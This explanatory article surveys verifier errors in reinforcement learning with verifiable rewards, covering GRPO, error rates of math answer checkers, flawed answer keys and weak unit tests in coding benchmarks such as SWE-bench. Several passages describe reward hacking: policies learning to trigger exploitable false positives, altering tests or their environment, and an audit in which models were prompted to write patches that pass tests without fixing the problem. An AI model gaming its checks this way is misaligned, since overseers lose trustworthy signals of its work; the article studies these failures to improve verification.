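# Verifier Errors, Noisy Rewards and Spurious Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

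## How training with verifiable rewards works and what counts as a verifier error

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic checker marks every attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the attempts marked right more likely and those marked wrong less likely. The model sees no worked solutions during this stage. The checker's verdict is its main feedback, so a wrong verdict directly affects what the model learns.

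The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one response it produces during training. The verifier, or checker, is the program (sometimes another model) that decides whether a rollout earns the reward.

### The training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a probability question whose correct answer is 1/2. The policy writes a group of responses, and the verifier extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the answer key. For a programming task, the verifier instead runs each program against a suite of tests. Responses that pass get a reward of 1, and those that fail get 0. The algorithm then compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the policy's parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total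 of 512 responses per step.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each response receives an advantage:

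$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update reinforces responses with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures only how a response did against others for the same prompt.

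In an example group of four responses to the probability question, two are correct, but one of those two gives the answer as a decimal. The table compares a checker that makes no errors with one that accepts only the exact characters "1/2".

| Final answer | Reward, error-free checker | Advantage | Reward, crude checker | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
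| 1/4 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2/3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The crude checker's one mistake changes all four advantages. The update now suppresses the correct decimal answer as strongly as the two wrong ones, reinforces "1/2" more than before, and penalises the wrong answers less. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

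GRPO turns these advantages into an update by maximising a clipped objective. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and token $t$ of response $i$ contributes the term

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The algorithm averages these terms over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, then over prompts, and subtracts a penalty:

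$$\text{objective} = \text{average of } \ell_{i,t} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the response. Clipping limits how far one batch can move that ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth, so a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. With a negative advantage, the objective stops lowering the probability once it has fallen by a fifth. The limit resets with the next batch. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for drifting from a saved reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

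The value of $\varepsilon$ varies widely. In the first reinforcement learning stage of its main model, DeepSeek set it to 10, which leaves the policy almost unclipped. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that low values degrade performance and high values can make training unstable. Clipping is also one of the proposed explanations in the debate over random rewards.

Every token in a response carries the same advantage, so if one contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the response.

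### Where the method came from, and why people trusted it

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 models into assistants. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the rest of that method but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It used PPO rather than GRPO, and about 30,000 prompts drawn from school and competition mathematics and from instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as a simplified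 form of earlier techniques, some of which had already trained models on answer matching in mathematics.

RLVR became widely used after DeepSeek's report in January 2025. DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model from a base model using reinforcement learning alone, which raised its score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most open reasoning models relied on RLVR by October 2026, when *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier error.

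Verifiable rewards were appealing partly because they seemed hard to hack. A policy hacks its reward when it raises the reward without doing the task, and learned reward models are notorious for allowing this. DeepSeek cited this problem and the resources needed for retraining as its reasons for not using neural reward models in its reasoning tasks. A rule that checks a boxed number against an answer key seems to prevent such hacking, since a confident tone or a longer explanation does not change the number. An earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal even presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

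*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, cautioned early on that existing algorithms fully trust the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that the signal is reliable on very complex tasks. It noted that about a fifth of the labels were wrong even in a carefully annotated dataset of solution steps.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier rewards. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, define a rate for each and combine the two into a single number:

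$$\text{FPR} = P(r=1 \mid \text{incorrect}), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(r=0 \mid \text{correct}), \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

$J$, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the chance that a correct response earns the reward minus the chance that an incorrect one does. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A verifier that decides by coin toss has $J = 0$, and so does one that accepts everything, because both reward correct and incorrect responses at the same rate. A verifier that rewards every incorrect response and no correct ones has $J = -1$.

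$J$ does not distinguish false negatives from false positives. A checker that rejects a fifth of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has $J = 0.8$, as does one that accepts a fifth of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones.

Even with a high $J$, a checker can give most of its rewards to incorrect responses. Suppose a policy solves only 5% of its attempts at some hard problems, and the checker has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so that $J = 0.85$. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are correct and the checker rewards 45 of them. It also rewards about 48 of the 950 incorrect ones, which is more than half of all the rewards. This doesn't necessarily ruin training, because a correct response is still 18 times as likely to be rewarded as an incorrect one.

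### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Error rates only partly describe a verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by whether a policy could learn anything from them.

A verifier error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The error rates for correct and incorrect responses then stay constant as the policy changes. For example, if a tired teacher mismarks one script in twenty, whatever it contains, pupils cannot adapt to the errors. Experimenters usually imitate random errors by flipping rewards with a fixed probability.

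A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or response. For example, an online homework page that accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2" makes systematic errors. Pupils soon learn to type decimals, so their marks go up and the page's false-negative rate goes down, even though its grading rule hasn't changed. A model can adapt to its verifier in the same way during training, so an error rate measured before a run may no longer be accurate by the end.

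Systematic false positives are the worrying case because training can teach the policy to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built verifiers with such errors, including one that rewards every response containing a chosen word and another that accepts answers close to the right number. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A verifier that wrongly accepts anything in Latin does no harm if the policy never writes Latin, but it may do a lot of harm if the policy occasionally does. Inspecting the verifier alone therefore can't show whether a false positive is exploitable.

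### Where errors enter the loop

The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. A wrong key causes both kinds of error, since the verifier rejects correct responses and rewards those that match the key's wrong answer.

Even when the answer key is correct, the verifier must find the final answer in a response before comparing it with the key. For school-mathematics problems, *Tulu 3* extracted the last number in the response. That usually works, but if a response ended "so she has 12 apples, 3 more than the 9 she started with", the verifier would extract 9 instead of 12. DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. This removes the ambiguity, but the verifier may then reject a correct answer because it is outside the box.

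Errors can also arise in the comparison itself, as with the crude checker in the table, or in the test suite if the task is code. Tests check a program on only a few inputs, so a program can pass them and still be wrong on others. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that asks for a function to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The correct outputs in its three tests are "false" for 70, "false" for 23 and "true" for 73, so a function that only checks whether the input equals 73 passes all three. Tests can also reject good programs. The paper reports that its dataset included vague questions (how many squares are there in a rectangle?) and tests that required conversions the description never mentioned.

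Gupta and Joshi add another entry point for errors. If the policy can act on a computer during the task, it may be able to alter the tests or the environment they run in.

### What counts as a correct response

All these definitions depend on what counts as a correct response, which is partly the reward designer's choice. DeepSeek based its accuracy reward on the final answer alone and put no constraint on the reasoning. By that standard, a lucky guess is correct and rewarding it is not an error. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, the same guess is a false positive, and every answer-matching checker has a higher false-positive rate even though its code hasn't changed.

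Some researchers evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on final outcomes with ones trained on human labels for each step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses a model to check solutions step by step. One of the errors it lists is "solution by guess", which means giving a few worked examples where a general argument was needed. The benchmark *PRIME* (2026), built from university textbooks and exams, tests whether verifiers can judge if a solution's reasoning agrees with its outcome.

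Most work on verifier error judges correctness by the final answer, because counting a checker's mistakes requires establishing the truth independently, and that is much easier for a number than for a proof. For code, a common convention calls a program correct if it passes the tests. Under that convention the tests cannot produce a false positive, so counting their errors requires an outside standard, such as a larger test suite or a person reading the code.

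### Measures, benchmarks and models

The convention about tests comes from work on code generation, as does the usual way of scoring repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following over all problems:

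$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct samples out of 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. This gap matters because a model may be able to reach an answer that it rarely gives. Training can raise pass@1 just by making such answers more frequent.

The same few benchmarks appear in study after study:

- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* picked at random from the test set of MATH.
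- AMC refers to problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, usually the 2023 round.
- AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 come from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each year has 30 problems with whole-number answers, so one problem moves the score by 3.3 points.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is the dataset from Austin and colleagues: 974 short Python tasks with three tests each.

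So do a few families of models:

- Qwen2.5 is a family of general-purpose models from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- Qwen2.5-Math is its mathematical offshoot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how they trained Qwen2.5 models further on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by an earlier Qwen model.
- Llama 3 is Meta's family of models with downloadable weights, including versions 3.1 and 3.2.
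- OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data and saved checkpoints from partway through training.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5-Math report appeared in September 2024, before AIME 2025 was held but years after the MATH problems were put online.

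### Two puzzles

Published studies appear to disagree about how much verifier error training can tolerate. Some conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and others that noisy data is destructive. Errors might only slow learning down, or they might change where it ends up, which is the distinction the title *Rate or Fate?* refers to.

The other puzzle is that some models improve after training on rewards that carry no information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define a random reward as a fair coin toss, independent of both the prompt and the response. Its $J$ is zero, and so is the expected advantage of every response, so the updates should cancel out over many groups and leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math models have scored much higher on MATH-500 after training on random rewards,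 and even on rewards for incorrect answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a large gain from coin tosses in an OLMo 2 checkpoint. Other models have gained little or got worse. Researchers call rewards spurious when they have little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Because a coin toss carries no information about correctness, any gain from it has to come from what the model had already learned, from the update rule, or from how the benchmark measures accuracy.

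## Audits of mathematics answer checkers and answer keys

Most RLVR training on mathematics relies on rule-based checkers, programs that use fixed rules to compare a response's final answer with the answer key. Audits consistently find that these checkers rarely accept wrong answers but regularly reject correct ones written in an unexpected form. The published error rates vary widely, partly because the audits count different things.

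### How a rule-based checker works

Hugging Face's open-source checker, *Math-Verify*, works in three steps, and simpler checkers use cruder versions of them. First, it extracts the final answer by trying a list of text patterns, from the most specific to the loosest, giving priority to the last match in the response. Then it normalises the answer by stripping units, repairing malformed LaTeX (the typesetting code models usually use for mathematics) and converting the result into an algebraic expression. Finally, it tests whether the expression equals the key by comparing the text, then the numerical values within a tolerance, and also by checking whether the difference between the two simplifies to zero.

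Suppose the key is one half, written in LaTeX as `\frac{1}{2}`. A response that ends with `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` fails at extraction if the checker only looks for a line beginning "Answer:". A response with `\dfrac{1}{2}`, the same fraction in larger type, fails at normalisation if the checker doesn't convert one command into the other. A response of 0.5 can pass both steps and still fail if the checker compares the answers as text.

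The sizes of these failures can be startling. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scores the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, a later Qwen model, to the MATH-500 problems in three ways:

| Extraction | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only | Text | 18.55% |
| "Answer:" line or box | Text | 78.15% |
| Math-Verify | Algebraic | 96.35% |

Reading boxed answers adds almost 60 points, and recognising equivalent expressions adds another 18. The 60-point gain is extreme because the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, while Qwen3 had been trained to box its answers. When Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models on a public ranking in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), scores on 1,324 hard MATH problems rose by only 4.66 points on average. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old checker could not read boxed answers.

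Normalisation can also damage an answer. The leaderboard's old checker read the plane equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ as the number 0. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, warns that parsing the answer key directly can also alter the expression.

Hugging Face deliberately built at least one false negative into Math-Verify to prevent an exploitable false positive. By default, the checker rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the answer key gives the interval (1, 2). Many problems ask for the solution of an inequality, and a policy could otherwise learn to copy the inequality from the question instead of solving it.

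### How often checkers reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement of both kinds of error on model outputs. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o judged whether each response agreed with the answer key. Two people also judged 1,000 examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

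Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. The table gives recall for three checkers on responses from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker from verl, a popular training framework, mainly matches text, while the other two interpret LaTeX.

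| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on every mathematics set and at least 0.98 on the general-science set, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. But even the best checker on that set rejected 42% of correct answers. In mathematics, checkers typically rejected correct answers such as 45° where the key has π/4, or a written-out polynomial where the key has a binomial coefficient.

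A checker with high precision can still have a high false-positive rate. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly and the checker accepts 837 of those, a recall of 0.93. If its precision is 0.99, it also accepts about 8 of the 100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of about 8%. The checker's precision looks better with a stronger model because there are fewer wrong answers to accept.

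Recall was lower on the stronger models' responses. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers are more difficult to match. If they are right, a checker's false-negative rate could rise during a training run as the policy starts solving such problems. They also had a small language model recheck rejected answers. This raised average recall on mathematics by about 3 points, but on the Skywork-OR1 problems precision fell from 0.99 to 0.95.

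Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *TinyV*, where 38.5% of the answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, were judged correct on review. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of over 250,000 problems, and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models then re-marked these answers, and both accepted 87,000 of them. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the accepted answers by hand and found that 199 were correct. They did not review the other rejected answers, so the true number of correct ones may be higher. They also used their results to build a small model that corrects rewards during training.

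The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not a false-negative rate, and the two can differ greatly. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right and the checker rejects 7% of its correct answers, the checker rejects 63 correct answers along with the 100 wrong ones, so 39% of the rejected answers are correct. At four responses per problem, Big-Math yields about a million responses, which suggests a false-negative rate of around 10%, or more if many responses had no boxed answer. That is close to what Huang and colleagues measured, and to the 10.4% (with no false positives) that Gupta and Joshi cite from another study of a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

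The most common cause of correct answers being rejected in Xu and colleagues' sample was ordinary language in either the response or the answer key. Formatting was second, followed by differences in notation, such as intervals versus inequalities. For problems from a set of Chinese school exercises, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

### The same answers under four configurations

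Both of those audits need a person or a model to judge which responses are correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided this by applying 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop, cannot change an answer's value, so any rejection is a false negative. Others, such as adding 1 to a whole number, always change the value, so any acceptance is a false positive. Four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts in total.

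| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The last two rows are both Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. Naming Math-Verify as the checker is therefore not enough for others to reproduce a report's rewards. The cascade crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted all the others. If the training code gives zero reward for a crash, the crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection.

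The headline spread of 41 points depends partly on which answers are counted. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is claimed to handle, so the first column covers between 22,953 and 31,266 rewrites, depending on the checker. Removing the synthetic answers narrows the spread to 31 points and swaps the top two checkers.

Xin also concludes that whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, cause most failures. They account for 93.0% of failures for Math-Verify with LaTeX, which accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. But about half of all the equivalent rewrites were changes to whitespace or punctuation, and the checker failed on 37.2% of these, compared with 37.5% of rewrites involving sets. The audit shows that these trivial failures exist and would be easy to fix, but the 93% figure depends on the mix of rewrites that Xin chose.

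Xin found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. For a key of 500, the answer 501 is off by 0.2%, and the cascade rejects it. For a key of 10,000, the answer 10,001 is off by only 0.01%, and the cascade accepts it. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or higher. The overall false-positive rate on off-by-one answers, 16.0%, doesn't show this threshold and mostly reflects how many large numbers the sample contained. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

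The flaw would do no harm on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but on counting problems with large answers it would reward the mistake that solvers tend to make.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

The audits above mostly can't detect a wrong or incomplete key, because they treat agreement with the key as correctness.

Errors in answer keys seem rare for simple problems. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 randomly chosen test problems from GSM8K and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. The search began with problems on which OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key, so it would have missed any mistake that o3 also made.

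Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found errors in the answer key while preparing an experiment on training with wrong labels. They started from an existing dataset of supposedly incorrect answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR problems. They checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the "incorrect" answers with these lists using Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge. The answer key was incomplete for 9.0% of the dataset. They removed 16.4% of the dataset as correct, which includes both these cases and answers that a weak equivalence check had missed.

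Both percentages come from a dataset containing only problems on which the model and the key appeared to disagree, where bad keys are concentrated, so neither is an error rate for DeepScaleR as a whole. Even for this dataset, the 16.4% is uncertain. The first hand check suggests the true rate is higher, but the procedure was designed to discard an answer when in doubt, which inflates the measured rate.

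Zhu and Kang consider errors in answer keys harder to fix than errors in checkers, since engineers can often fix a checker once they know what it gets wrong. A better checker doesn't correct a bad key, and may apply the key's errors more consistently.

### Whether errors cluster within a group

A wrong answer key affects every response to its problem. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the key is wrong, all eight get zero, and the policy learns nothing from their rewards. A checker's mistakes might cluster in the same way, because responses to one prompt tend to express the answer in the same form. Several analyses of noisy rewards assume instead that each response's error is independent of the others.

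Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if errors are no more alike within groups than between them, and 1 if every group is either all errors or none. Xin's estimate was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.500 to 0.560. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective sample size:

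$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + (8-1)\times 0.530} \approx 1.70$$

By this calculation, eight responses to one prompt provide about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 responses to unrelated prompts. The clustering was strong for square roots (0.69), intervals and tuples (0.66) and fractions (0.47), and close to zero for answers with units or percent signs.

Shared difficulty offers a rival explanation, which Xin acknowledges and Gupta and Joshi also raise. Some prompts may simply be more prone to error than others. If errors are independent once the prompt is fixed, and prompt $x$ has error probability $p_x$, the pooled correlation is

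$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_x)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_x$. Let half the prompts have an error probability of 5% and the other half 75%. The formula gives 0.51, almost exactly Xin's figure, although no response's error has any influence on another's. Sorting answers by form only partly removes this effect, because problems with square roots and intervals may also be harder.

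Xin collected human labels for 5,556 responses but did not use them to calculate the 0.530 correlation, which came from the rule-based checkers' verdicts against the key. Without an independent record of which verdicts were wrong, it is hard to separate a checker's mistakes from the model's, which cluster by difficulty. In the same data, about 65% of groups received eight identical rewards, compared with the roughly 9% expected from independent responses to equally difficult problems. Xin notes that differences in difficulty could explain some of that gap even with a perfect checker.

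The evidence is thus compatible with errors being independent given the prompt, as the analyses of noisy rewards require. Settling the question would take human labels for whole groups of responses to the same prompt.

### What changes once the policy is training

All these audits score a fixed set of outputs, which is enough to find bugs. A tolerance that accepts 10,001 as 10,000 will do so in any run that uses the same checker and settings. Predicting how often a bug will matter is harder, because that depends on the policy's outputs.

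Disagreement on artificial rewrites is a poor guide to how often the choice of checker changes the sign of an advantage. In Xin's data from Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching between four rule-based configurations changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The rewrite audit found 49.9% disagreement, though it used a different set of four configurations. Xin attributes the low rate to the model's mostly clean, boxed answers, on which the configurations agree.

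The outputs also change during training. Xu and colleagues rechecked rollouts while two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on 5,000 difficult problems, and found that Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about a fifth of them on average. By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one wrongly rejected rollout. These two percentages are cumulative, so they don't show that the checker got worse.

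A change in answer format alone can look like a large change in ability. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* gives results for Qwen3-8B before and after training to write shorter solutions. With the checker that reads only "Answer:" lines, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 18.55% to 84.97%. With Math-Verify, it fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. The trained model had started to follow the requested format and sometimes left out the box, so Math-Verify missed some of its answers. A second pass over the "Answer:" lines recovered 3.23 points, nearly all of the apparent loss.

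Exploitable false positives are the hardest errors to predict from a fixed sample, because a trigger absent from the sample may become common once the policy earns rewards for using it. Gupta and Joshi suspect that static audits understate how often this happens, but they found no study that had measured it directly during reinforcement learning.

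## Audits of unit tests and model judges

Two correct programs for the same task can have entirely different code, so a code checker can't compare a response with an answer key. Instead, it runs the program on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. When no program can check a response, as with a medical answer, developers often use a language model as a judge. The audits only partly support the common beliefs that rules reject too many correct responses and that judges and unit tests accept too many incorrect ones.

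### Why unit tests accept wrong programs

As the MBPP task about reversed numbers showed, a test suite catches a fault only if one of its inputs triggers the fault. Tests can also miss ordinary mistakes. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but uses zero as its initial maximum. It wrongly returns zero for a list of negative numbers, but passes if every test list contains a positive number.

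HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems released in 2021, gave early evidence of how much the number of tests affects scores. In 2023 Liu and colleagues expanded its tests 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest resulting drops in models' pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k.

The same project extended MBPP from about 3 tests per task to about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from a small Qwen coding model before training it, and kept those that passed the original tests. The extended tests rejected 15.30% of these programs. They rejected none on 143 of the 216 tasks analysed, so the errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks.

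The 15.30% is a share of accepted programs, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs pass the original tests and 15.3% of those are wrong. If the tests never reject a correct program, they have accepted 77 of 577 wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 13%. If 900 of a better model's 1,000 programs pass and the same share of those are wrong, the tests have accepted 138 of 238 wrong programs, a rate of 58%.

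The extended tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests during training but failed the extended ones, and judged 47.57% to be wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In most of the other cases, the extra tests were faulty, used inputs the task doesn't allow, assumed a different convention or hit a time limit. The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as the audit identified more faulty tests. For two other small models, the estimates were 45.37% and 62.78%. Zhang's correction for faulty tests lowers the 15.30% only to 13.71%. Halving the 15.30% because of the 47.57% estimate would be wrong, since the two figures describe different sets of programs.

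*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect solutions that pass every test. Across 257 problems, adding generated tests cut the average rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. Adding tests cannot raise this rate, because a program must pass all of them, but each new test might wrongly reject a correct program.

### Wrong patches in real software projects

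SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a patch to the project's code. The tests come from the developers' original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that fix modified, so a patch can break something else and still pass.

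Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that would pass the tests on 49 of these tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then compared the behavior of each passing patch with that of the developers' reference patch. On 11 tasks (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. An earlier version of the audit, without this comparison, gave 28.6% because it also counted three tasks where the supposed exploits were the correct fix.

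The share rose to 57.8% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the attacker, so it depends on the attacker's skill as well as the tests. A patch that behaves differently may also be a valid alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions lowers the two shares to 8.2% and 21.8%.

These figures give the share of tasks that an attacker can beat, and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary model passes with a wrong patch. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, from the data used to train an open coding agent. On an input the description mentions, 19.4% of the patches gave a different result from the reference. A model reviewing those cases judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review put the plausible range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of them. In a newer training set from Nvidia, the share was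 2.3%.

Weak tests matter less when a program starts out almost correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests models on repairing buggy programs, and its reviewers rejected only 4 of 216 patches (1.85%) that passed the tests but differed from the known solution. The paper suggests that the tests only need to check the small part of the program that the model changed.

### Tests that reject correct programs

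A test written for one fix may require details specific to that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

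OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not a false-negative rate or an estimate for the whole benchmark. It is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Such tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter from the software's release notes that the task did not state.

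OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that advice after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The flaws included overly strict tests and tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. It assigned 403 of these to categories of defect that make correct solutions fail: unstated requirements, contradictions between description and tests, and faults in the grading setup. Another 56 had tests that missed part of the change or descriptions that gave away too much. The figure of 403 overstates how often the benchmark rejected correct solutions, because for 223 of those tasks the only specific repair was a change to grading files, such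 as limiting which tests run.

The imbalance also reflects how people look for defects. They investigate when a good patch fails, but a bad patch that passes looks like a success. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

Measuring both error rates requires checking the attempts that passed the tests as well as those that failed. The company Datacurve did this for 30 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro before the repair, with attempts from ten model configurations. VentureBeat reports that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong implementations and rejected 24% of correct ones. On a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. A language model decided which implementations were correct, so its mistakes affect all four figures.

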